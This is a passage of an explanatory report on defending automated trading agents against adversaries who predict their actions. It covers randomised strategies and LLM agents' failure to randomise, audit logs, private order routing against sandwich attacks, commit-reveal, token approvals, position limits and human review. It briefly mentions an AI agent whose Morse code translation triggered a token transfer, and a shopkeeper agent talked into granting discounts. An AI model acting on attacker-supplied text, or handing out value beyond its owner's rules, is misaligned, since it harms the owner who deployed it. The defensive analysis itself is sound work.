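These results concern agents that know something the market does not. A fund that is only investing new deposits has no such information, and it may do better by announcing its trade in advance, as in the theory of sunshine trading.

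### Hiding a destination

An agent can also hide its purpose among harmless actions. In Erturk and Xu's *Anonymous Stochastic Routing* (2020), an agent travels through a network to reach one particular stop. An adversary sees the whole route and tries to guess which stop was the agent's goal.

Suppose the agent plans a route of nine stops and is equally likely to place its goal at any of them. On average it reaches the goal at the fifth stop, and the adversary has a one in nine chance of guessing which stop is the goal. More generally, if the agent takes *w* steps on average to reach its goal, it can reduce the adversary's chance to about 1/(2*w* − 1) in a large network where every stop connects to every other. The agent must keep going after reaching the goal, because otherwise the adversary could tell that the last stop was the goal.

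Sometimes the agent can't control every step, for instance because a failed connection sends it elsewhere. Erturk and Xu found that insisting on the original route can multiply the delay. It is better to choose deliberate detours that look just like the accidental stops, so that the accidental stops become part of the disguise. If the agent takes an average of five steps to reach the goal and half of all moves go to a random stop, their formula puts the adversary's chance at about 11.4 per cent instead of 11.1.

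Decoys are practical when they add little to an agent's expenses. For example, an agent that wants the price of one token can request prices for nine, so that whoever runs the price service can't tell which token interests it. Buying nine tokens to hide an interest in one would usually cost more in fees than an adversary could take from the agent.

*Deception in Optimal Control* (Ornik and Topcu, 2018) shows how a decoy can be more effective when the agent knows how the adversary forms its beliefs. In the paper's example, robbers first head towards a bank they don't plan to rob, so that the police have little time to change their minds. An agent that is wrong about how its adversary thinks would gain nothing from the detour.

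### When many agents run the same strong model

*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) tested how much an agent gains from a stronger model when others use it too, which bears on whether an owner could rely on a stronger model instead of randomising. Eleven agents played the minority game, in which everyone chooses side A or B at once and the side with fewer players wins. Winners gain 1 and losers lose 1. Some agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All of them saw which side had won each of the last three rounds.

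In a second version, every agent also received a private random number each round, which it could use or ignore. The table shows how much more the Pro agents earned per round than the Flash-Lite agents, and how strongly the Pro agents' choices were correlated.

| Pro agents (of 11) | Advantage | Advantage with random number | Correlation | Correlation with random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | −0.04 | | |
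| 2 | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −0.04 | +0.03 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.24 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

A single Pro agent did slightly better than the others, though it still lost 0.13 a round and the difference could be due to chance. The advantage disappeared with two or three Pro agents, and six did clearly worse than the Flash-Lite agents. Six is a majority of eleven, so whenever all six agreed, they all lost. When all eleven agents ran on Pro, they each lost 0.40 a round, compared with about 0.25 for eleven players choosing by coin toss.

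The random number made the Pro agents' choices less alike in two of the three groups, but it did not restore their advantage. It also removed the single agent's small lead. One reason is that the agents hardly used the number. A simple way to use it would be to choose A whenever it was below one half. The Pro agents' choices matched that rule in 58 per cent of cases, where chance alone gives 50, which suggests that about a sixth of their choices followed the number. The Flash-Lite agents mentioned the number in 88 per cent of their explanations but matched the rule only 52 per cent of the time.

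The right amount of randomness also depends on how many others use the same model. Chong and colleagues estimated how strongly agents lean towards one side after the same history, on a scale from 0 (evenly split) to 1 (always the same side). A Pro agent's lean was 0.47 and a Flash-Lite agent's was 0.08. Six Pro agents therefore have a combined lean of about 2.8, against 0.4 for five Flash-Lite agents. If the two groups lean in opposite directions, the Pro agents win on average only when their combined lean is smaller. By the paper's formula, that would require each Pro agent to replace about 86 per cent of its choices with coin tosses. With two Pro agents, 26 per cent would be enough.

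An owner rarely knows how many competitors run the same model, so this rate would be hard to set. The experiment is also small, with one to three runs of each version and one pair of models. It included no adversary, and the Pro agents lost because they crowded together.

### Asking a language model to choose at random

Language models have trouble following even explicit probabilities. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, in a separate conversation each time. When they asked for "1" 49 per cent of the time, the models answered "0" almost every time. All eight models they tested switched abruptly from "0" to "1" at 50 per cent, as if they had been asked for the more likely answer.

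In a problem from genetics, five models correctly reasoned that they should choose one option 40 per cent of the time, but then nearly always chose the other. Foster's models similarly failed to carry out their own mixed strategy in matching pennies.

Asking a model for several answers at once brings the average closer to the target but makes the answers predictable in a new way. When Yang and Zhang requested ten answers, each with a 15 per cent chance of being "1", most models usually gave exactly one "1". Independent draws would do that only about 35 per cent of the time. An opponent who had already seen the "1" could expect zeros for the rest of the batch.

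Newer models have the same problem. Foster gave six models from 2026 a similar task with nine target probabilities between 1 and 99 per cent. None followed them reliably, even when shown a record of their earlier choices. A tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 improved the results sharply. In matching pennies, though, most models remained exploitable even with the tool, which helps an agent follow the probabilities it chooses but doesn't stop it from choosing the wrong ones.

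### Why temperature does not help

Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each next word or part of a word. Yang and Zhang raised it to the maximum of 2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this had essentially no effect on how predictable the model was.

A temperature of *T* raises the odds between two words to the power 1/*T*. Suppose a model chooses "sell" over "hold" 99 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, or odds of 99 to 1. At a temperature of 2, the odds fall to the square root of 99, or about 10 to 1, and the model still chooses "sell" 91 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 75 per cent would take a temperature of about 4.2. No temperature can bring the preferred word below 50 per cent, so if the safest mix favours the other action, changing the temperature can't produce that mix.

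The original odds also vary with the wording of the prompt, so a temperature that gives the right mix of actions for one news story gives a different mix for the next. If the model reasons before answering, it has usually settled on an action before it writes its answer. A higher temperature then changes the wording of its reasoning more than its decision. A very high temperature produces unusable replies.

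It is safer for the model or its owner to set the probabilities and for ordinary code to draw a random number and carry out the action. If action A should have a 25 per cent chance, the code draws a number between 0 and 1 and chooses A if it is below 0.25. The numbers must come from a secure generator, because an adversary who can guess the starting value, or seed, can reproduce every draw. If the seed is the time at which the agent started, for example, the adversary may have few possibilities to try.

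### Trust and audit

An agent can be unpredictable to opponents and still fully traceable for its owner if the owner logs the random seed, fixes the permitted actions in advance and hides both from opponents. Randomness therefore may not conflict with the consistency that Rabanser and colleagues expect of a reliable agent.

A fund that has to buy 10,000 shares by the close, for example, might allow orders of 100 to 900 shares, at least two minutes apart, below a price limit. Its trading code then chooses sizes and times at random within those bounds and completes the purchase on time.

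The agent's log should record what the agent saw, the probabilities it used, the random draw and the action. An auditor can then rerun the code with the same seed and check that every action follows from its draw. If a language model set the probabilities, the log should include its reply, because the same prompt may produce a different reply next time. The owner can prove that it did not pick a convenient seed afterwards by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed beforehand and revealing the seed once no future action depends on it.

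Auditors can also check how often the agent chooses each option. If it is meant to choose A with a probability of 25 per cent, it should do so between about 223 and 277 times in 1,000 independent decisions, with 95 per cent confidence. Auditors need to check each kind of situation separately. In one version of Foster's game, Gemma 4 chose the option listed first in all 1,440 replies, but its overall split was exactly even because Foster had reversed the order in half the prompts.

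Customers may find it unfair if an agent randomly quotes them different prices, even if the owner keeps a thorough log. Owners should keep actions like pricing consistent across customers and randomise only where an opponent would profit from knowing the agent's choice in advance.

### When to fix the rule instead

Randomising works if the opponent needs to know the agent's next action, but does little if knowing its average behaviour is enough. The Oslo robot moved its prices by the same amount after every trade, however small. If its owner had made the size of each move random, with an average of 0.20 kroner, five small purchases would still have raised the robot's bid by one krone on average, and the traders would have made about the same profit over many attempts. Making small trades move the price less would have removed the profit.

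Randomness is also weak protection when the opponent can keep trying without penalty. If Anthropic's shopkeeper agent had granted only one discount request in five, chosen at random, a customer who asked ten times would still have had an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one. A rule that the agent never sells below cost limits the loss however often people ask.

A mean-based learner already randomises and is still exploitable, so its owner should switch to an algorithm with low swap regret instead of adding noise. Randomness also cannot protect an order that an attacker can see, so the owner has to hide the order by submitting it privately.

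An owner can decide between the two by simulating an opponent that knows the randomised rule and its probabilities but not the draws. If that opponent still makes a steady profit, the rule needs changing. If its profit disappears, the owner can compare the reward lost to randomising with the cost of a better rule. Even a faulty rule may be worth randomising for a few days while the owner repairs it, provided the opponent loses something with each failed attempt.

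## Hiding orders and limiting what a predicted action can cost

An owner can also protect an agent without changing its decisions. One approach is to hide each order until nobody can trade ahead of it. The other is to limit how much the agent can lose when an opponent predicts it correctly.

### Private submission

On Ethereum, firms called builders assemble the blocks. An agent can submit an order privately by sending it to a service that passes it straight to builders instead of broadcasting it. Outsiders first see the order when the block appears, after the trade is done. The agent's owner has to trust the service and every builder that receives the order, because they can all read it.

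Many services also auction the right to trade immediately after a user's order. A large purchase leaves a pool's price slightly above the price in other pools, so whoever sells there next can profit from the gap. The service shows the pending order to searchers, who are traders looking for such gaps, and the highest bidder gets the place behind it. The user commonly receives about 90 per cent of the bid, according to *Private MEV Protection RPCs* (Vinyas and Janicot, 2025). But the searchers learn about the order before it trades, so the user has to trust them too, or trust the service to reveal too little for them to exploit it.

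### How much safer private orders are

*Sandwiched and Silent* treated an order as private if a public archive had no record of it before it appeared in a block. It then looked for blocks in which one account traded both before and after somebody else's trade. It confirmed 2,932 attacks on private orders in November and December 2024, which cost the victims about $409,000 in total, with a median loss of $27. The paper does not calculate attack rates, but its counts allow a comparison with public orders.

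| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps, including victims | 3.65 million | 8.77 million |
| Confirmed victims | 123,030 | 3,126 |
| Share attacked | 3.4% | 0.04% |

Attackers hit public swaps about 95 times as often as private ones. That ratio depends on the paper's checks, which removed 84 per cent of the private victims in the original data but only 11 per cent of the public ones. Without the checks, the ratio is about 17. Traders who use private routes may also set tighter limits or use larger pools, which would make them poor targets on any route.

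Accidents on Ethereum give better evidence. The network sometimes drops a block after publishing it, which exposes every private order inside. Heimbach and colleagues found 56,730 private swaps exposed this way between January 2024 and June 2026. Attackers sandwiched 2,875 of them, or about one in 20, when the orders went into a later block. *Sandwiched and Silent* found a rate of about one in 2,800 for private swaps. The periods and methods differ, but the gap is so large that secrecy probably prevents most attacks.

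### Where the orders leaked

Heimbach and colleagues found 30,607 attacks on protected Ethereum orders and 1.79 million on public ones in their main search, which covers July 2023 to June 2026. They allowed up to five blocks between the attacker's two trades. Seven bots met their further requirement that at least two-thirds of a bot's attacks hit only private orders. Their code is similar, and the same account had either deployed each bot or funded the account that did. Six of them also took over from one another, each within a week. Heimbach and colleagues conclude that a single entity runs all seven.

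That finding depends partly on the two-thirds rule, because 31 bots qualify without it. The rule probably also excludes the largest attacker in *Sandwiched and Silent*, an address linked to jaredfromsubway.eth. That address made about 65 per cent of the private attacks but presumably attacked far more public orders than private ones. The two studies therefore seem to count largely different attackers. Heimbach and colleagues also found substantially fewer attacks for late 2024, partly because gaps in the archive had made some public orders look private.

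The seven bots seem to have worked with incomplete information. Their first trade was typically separated from the victim's by 58 transactions, compared with one in public attacks. About 8 per cent of their attacks made no gain even before fees, compared with 1 per cent of public ones. The bots spent 59 per cent of their gross profit on fees and kept about $255,000 over the three years.

*Sandwiched and Silent* suggests that someone inside the private services may have leaked orders or colluded with attackers, but it doesn't test this. Heimbach and colleagues checked whether the attacks clustered in particular builders' blocks and found no clear sign of it. They then looked at the auctions, and found that at least 63 per cent of the targeted orders had passed through one of four auction services. They describe two likely leaks:

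- **Combining two feeds.** MEV-Share publishes partial details of each order with a scrambled identifier. MEV Blocker mixes real orders with fakes. A searcher can scramble MEV Blocker's identifiers in the same way and look for matches in the MEV-Share feed. A match proves that the order is real and may supply missing details. An owner who uses both services for extra safety may therefore get less protection than either would give alone.
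- **Full disclosure.** Blink shows complete orders to searchers it has approved, and relies on them not to misuse the information. Its orders account for 62 per cent of the victims that the researchers could trace to an auction.

This doesn't prove that the attacker got the orders from these services, since they may also have leaked elsewhere. But many victims had nothing to gain from the auction. Among attacks whose first trade was in the same block as the victim's order, Heimbach and colleagues ruled out a profitable trade after 62 per cent of the victims' orders, usually because no other pool traded one of the tokens. They recommend that services stop showing such orders to searchers.

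The losses are far larger on Solana, a blockchain that sends orders to the next few block producers instead of broadcasting them. The same study counts 28 million attacks there, which earned attackers a net profit of $345 million. Until March 2024, half of the attacks occurred in blocks made by producers with an unusually high share of attacks. After large investors withdrew support from suspect producers, that figure dropped to 2 per cent, but attackers still carried out about 20,000 sandwich attacks a day, mainly against users of a few trading apps. One app, Axiom, had attached a "don't front-run" flag to 98.5 per cent of its users' sandwiched orders since the flag became available, but the flag applies to only one of the routes by which an order can reach a block.

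### What private submission costs

Vinyas and Janicot sent the same 273 transactions through four services in December 2024 and January 2025. Successful transactions took 1.34 to 1.86 blocks on average, or roughly 16 to 22 seconds. The paper gives two sets of success rates. In one, three services exceed 90 per cent and the fourth, Merkle, reaches 74 per cent. In the other, the same three reach 84 or 85 per cent and Merkle reaches 70 per cent.

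The study didn't include public submission, so it cannot show how much delay or failure private submission adds. The researchers rank MEV Blocker first and work for CoW DAO, the organisation behind it. Mao and colleagues put the added delay at 50 to 200 milliseconds, or 300 to 800 with an auction, but cite no source for these figures.

Secrecy also does nothing against an adversary who can predict the order, like the bot that traded ahead of the scripted wallets on Base.

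### Commit-and-reveal and encrypted orders

*Sandwiched and Silent* argues that lasting protection will probably have to come from the trading system itself, and names commit-and-reveal as one option. It works in three steps:

1. The agent combines its order with a long random number and publishes only a cryptographic fingerprint of the two.
2. The blockchain records the fingerprint, which fixes the order's place in the queue.
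3. The agent publishes the order and the random number. The trading contract checks them against the fingerprint and carries out the orders in the sequence of the queue.

The random number is especially important for a predictable agent. If a bot always spends $10,000 on one of 50 tokens, an adversary could, without the random number, calculate all 50 possible fingerprints and see which one matches.

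This scheme doesn't rely on an intermediary to keep orders secret. But a trader can refuse to reveal an order after the price moves the wrong way, so the system usually needs a deposit that the trader loses by not revealing it. The extra step adds at least one block, about 12 seconds on Ethereum, which is too slow for most arbitrage. The fingerprint also still reveals that a particular account is about to trade, so an adversary can predict the order if that account always makes the same trade.

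Encryption removes the trader's choice about whether to reveal an order. The agent encrypts its order so that only a committee can open it, for example any seven of ten members. The builder arranges the encrypted orders, and the committee opens them only after the sequence is final. The owner has to trust that no seven members will collude to open orders early, and that at least seven will be available when needed.

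Heimbach and colleagues point out that an order can still leak before the agent encrypts it, such as through the app that prepares it. Searchers also can't bid to trade behind an order they can't read, so the user may lose the auction payment. Some designs let searchers' programs examine orders inside isolated hardware, which allows the auction to continue but requires trust in the hardware.

### One price for a whole batch

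A batch auction collects all the orders that arrive within a set period and settles every trade in an asset at one price. An attacker that buys and sells in the same batch does both at the same price, so an ordinary sandwich attack earns nothing. Traders have to trust whoever collects the orders and calculates the price, because that party could leak orders or add its own just before the batch closes.

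An adversary can still exploit a predictable agent by trading in the batches before and after the agent's. Suppose each unit of net buying raises the price by 0.10 from a starting price of 100, and an agent always buys 100 units in the noon batch. Without an adversary, it pays 110 a unit. If an adversary buys 50 units in the previous batch for 105 each, the agent pays 115 a unit, and the adversary can sell its 50 units for 110 each in the next batch. The adversary gains 250, and the agent pays 500 more in total.

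### Approvals that end with the trade

The jaredfromsubway bot lost $7.5 million through token approvals that fake contracts had left unspent. The bot apparently approved only the amount of each trade, but this did not protect it. Resetting each approval to zero within the same transaction would have stopped the attack at the first unspent approval. A contributor to the forum thread *ERC-8255* notes that accounts able to bundle several steps can already do this. The reset adds a fee to every trade, which matters to a bot that often earns only a few dollars at a time.

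Two proposed standards would end approvals automatically. *ERC-7674* (Shape, Melnik and Croubois) would limit them to a single transaction, and *ERC-8255* (Salem, 2026) would make them expire after a set time.

An expiry time on approvals would have to be very short. By CertiK's block numbers, the unspent approvals built up in less than an hour, so a one-day limit would have changed nothing. Blockaid dates six approvals of about 92 WETH each, worth about $960,000 in total, to roughly six blocks before the drain, so the attacker could have used them even with a five-minute limit.

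Both standards also need support from the token's contract. The forum contributor expects older tokens such as USDT never to add this support, and USDT was one of the three tokens the bot lost. Another proposal, *ERC-8284*, puts the limit in the owner's account instead. The account records which contract may take which token, and how much of it, then erases the permission when the call ends.

An owner can also cap the total of the bot's open approvals to unfamiliar contracts. With a cap of 10 WETH, the attacker could have taken about $17,000 of the bot's WETH instead of $2.6 million. But an opponent who knows the cap can use it up by leaving approvals unspent, which would stop the bot from trading new tokens until somebody clears those approvals.

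### Approved counterparties

Blockaid recommends a list of approved tokens and trading venues, which its own product can enforce. Such a list would have stopped the attack even earlier, at the first $2 bait, if it had identified contracts by address rather than by name, because the fake tokens had copied the names of real ones.

The cost depends on what the agent does. A fund's agent that trades 30 well-known tokens would lose almost nothing, but the drained bot looked for price gaps in tokens it had never seen, so it would have lost those trades. If the owner adds contracts automatically after, say, a month without trouble, an attacker can keep a contract harmless for a month and attack once it has been added.

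A list of approved recipients would also have blocked the token transfer that Grok's Morse code translation triggered, even though both agents would still have responded as the attacker expected.

### Position limits and market depth

Hyperliquid's vault lost money because it had to take over positions too large to sell cheaply. A tight enough position limit would have stopped these attacks at the first step, when the traders built the positions. Hyperliquid already had a limit at the time of the JELLY attack, based on liquidity and open positions at major exchanges. The $4 million JELLY position was within it, according to iTiger's *JELLY Exposes HLP Risk Vulnerability, How Does Hyperliquid Counterattack?*

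A safe limit depends on market depth, meaning how much the vault can sell before the price falls too far. Suppose each $1 million of sales lowers the price by 1 per cent, and the failed trader's remaining collateral equals 2 per cent of the position. The vault can sell a $4 million position at an average of 2 per cent below the starting price, so the collateral just covers the $80,000 loss. It would sell an $8 million position at an average of 4 per cent below the starting price and lose $320,000, with only $160,000 of collateral to cover it.

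After the JELLY attack, Hyperliquid tied its limits to each token's market value. But market value counts every token in existence, whether or not anyone would buy it at today's price. *Large POPCAT Trades Result in $5 Million Loss for Hyperliquid Vault*, published by The Defiant, reports that a trader still built a POPCAT position of roughly $30 million in November 2025. ForkLog describes a similar attack in April 2026 using a token called FARTCOIN, with the positions spread over several addresses. Limits on single accounts would not stop this, so the exchange has to limit the total across all accounts. Lowering that limit also turns away honest traders, and the exchange loses their fees.

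Opponents can also try to raise the limit. A limit based on the current order book, for example, would have risen just before the POPCAT attack because of the buy orders that the trader later cancelled. Four Pillars' *Exploring Hyperliquid HLP Residual Attack Vectors* describes a possible attack on limits that grow with the vault. The attacker deposits a large sum, which raises the limit, then forces a loss on the vault and withdraws the deposit before other investors react. A waiting period for withdrawals would make this much riskier for the attacker. Basing the limit on several weeks of trading volume would make it harder to manipulate, though traders can fake volume by trading with themselves.

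### Pauses and human review

An alarm for unusual wins might have caught the trap, which a loss alarm missed. In less than a day, the drained bot's approvals to the fake contracts, which shared the same code, grew about 12,000-fold, from 0.007 to 92 WETH. A rule that paused trading with a group of contracts with identical code once the amounts had grown a hundredfold would have stopped the bot before it approved 8.6 WETH.

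A rule that pauses a bot based only on ten wins in a row would cause too many false alarms. A bot that makes 1,000 trades a day and wins 95 per cent of them would have about 30 runs of ten or more wins each day by chance. A competitor could also trigger the pause on purpose for about $20 by offering the bot ten trades that each earn it $2.

Human review has a similar weakness if its dollar threshold applies to each action separately. A $100,000 threshold would have caught the 92-WETH approvals, which were worth about $160,000 each. But an attacker who knew the threshold could have taken the same $7.5 million through 76 approvals of $99,000 each. A threshold on the total approved for all new contracts each day would be harder to avoid.

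Review also takes time. A price gap between pools may last only seconds, so a bot that waits for a person will miss the trade. The owner could instead let the bot trade freely up to a limit and review only requests to raise it. Blockaid reports that in another case it detected an attacker's preparations about six minutes before the theft, which is long enough for an automatic block but probably not long enough for a sleeping person to wake up and respond. Delay would matter much less for a transfer like the one from Grok's wallet, which didn't need to be sent within seconds.

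### Limits that the opponent can see

Slippage tolerance is the most familiar limit of this kind, and attackers on public routes push the price up to it. In 2022, Heimbach and Wattenhofer criticised the major decentralised exchanges for suggesting the same tolerance for every trade, regardless of the size of the trade or the pool.

Heimbach and Wattenhofer propose setting the tolerance so low that a sandwich would not cover the attacker's fees, but high enough that ordinary price changes rarely make the order fail. For a $10,000 purchase in a pool with $1 million on each side, cutting the tolerance from 1 to 0.1 per cent reduces the most an attacker can take from about $101 to about $10 before fees. If the fees for the attacker's two trades come to $12, the attack loses money even if the attacker knows the exact limit. The order will fail more often, though, because it can withstand only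 a 0.1 per cent price move against it. In their tests, which counted both failed trades and sandwich losses, the method cut traders' costs more than a hundredfold in some cases, compared with the fixed tolerance suggested by the exchange Uniswap.
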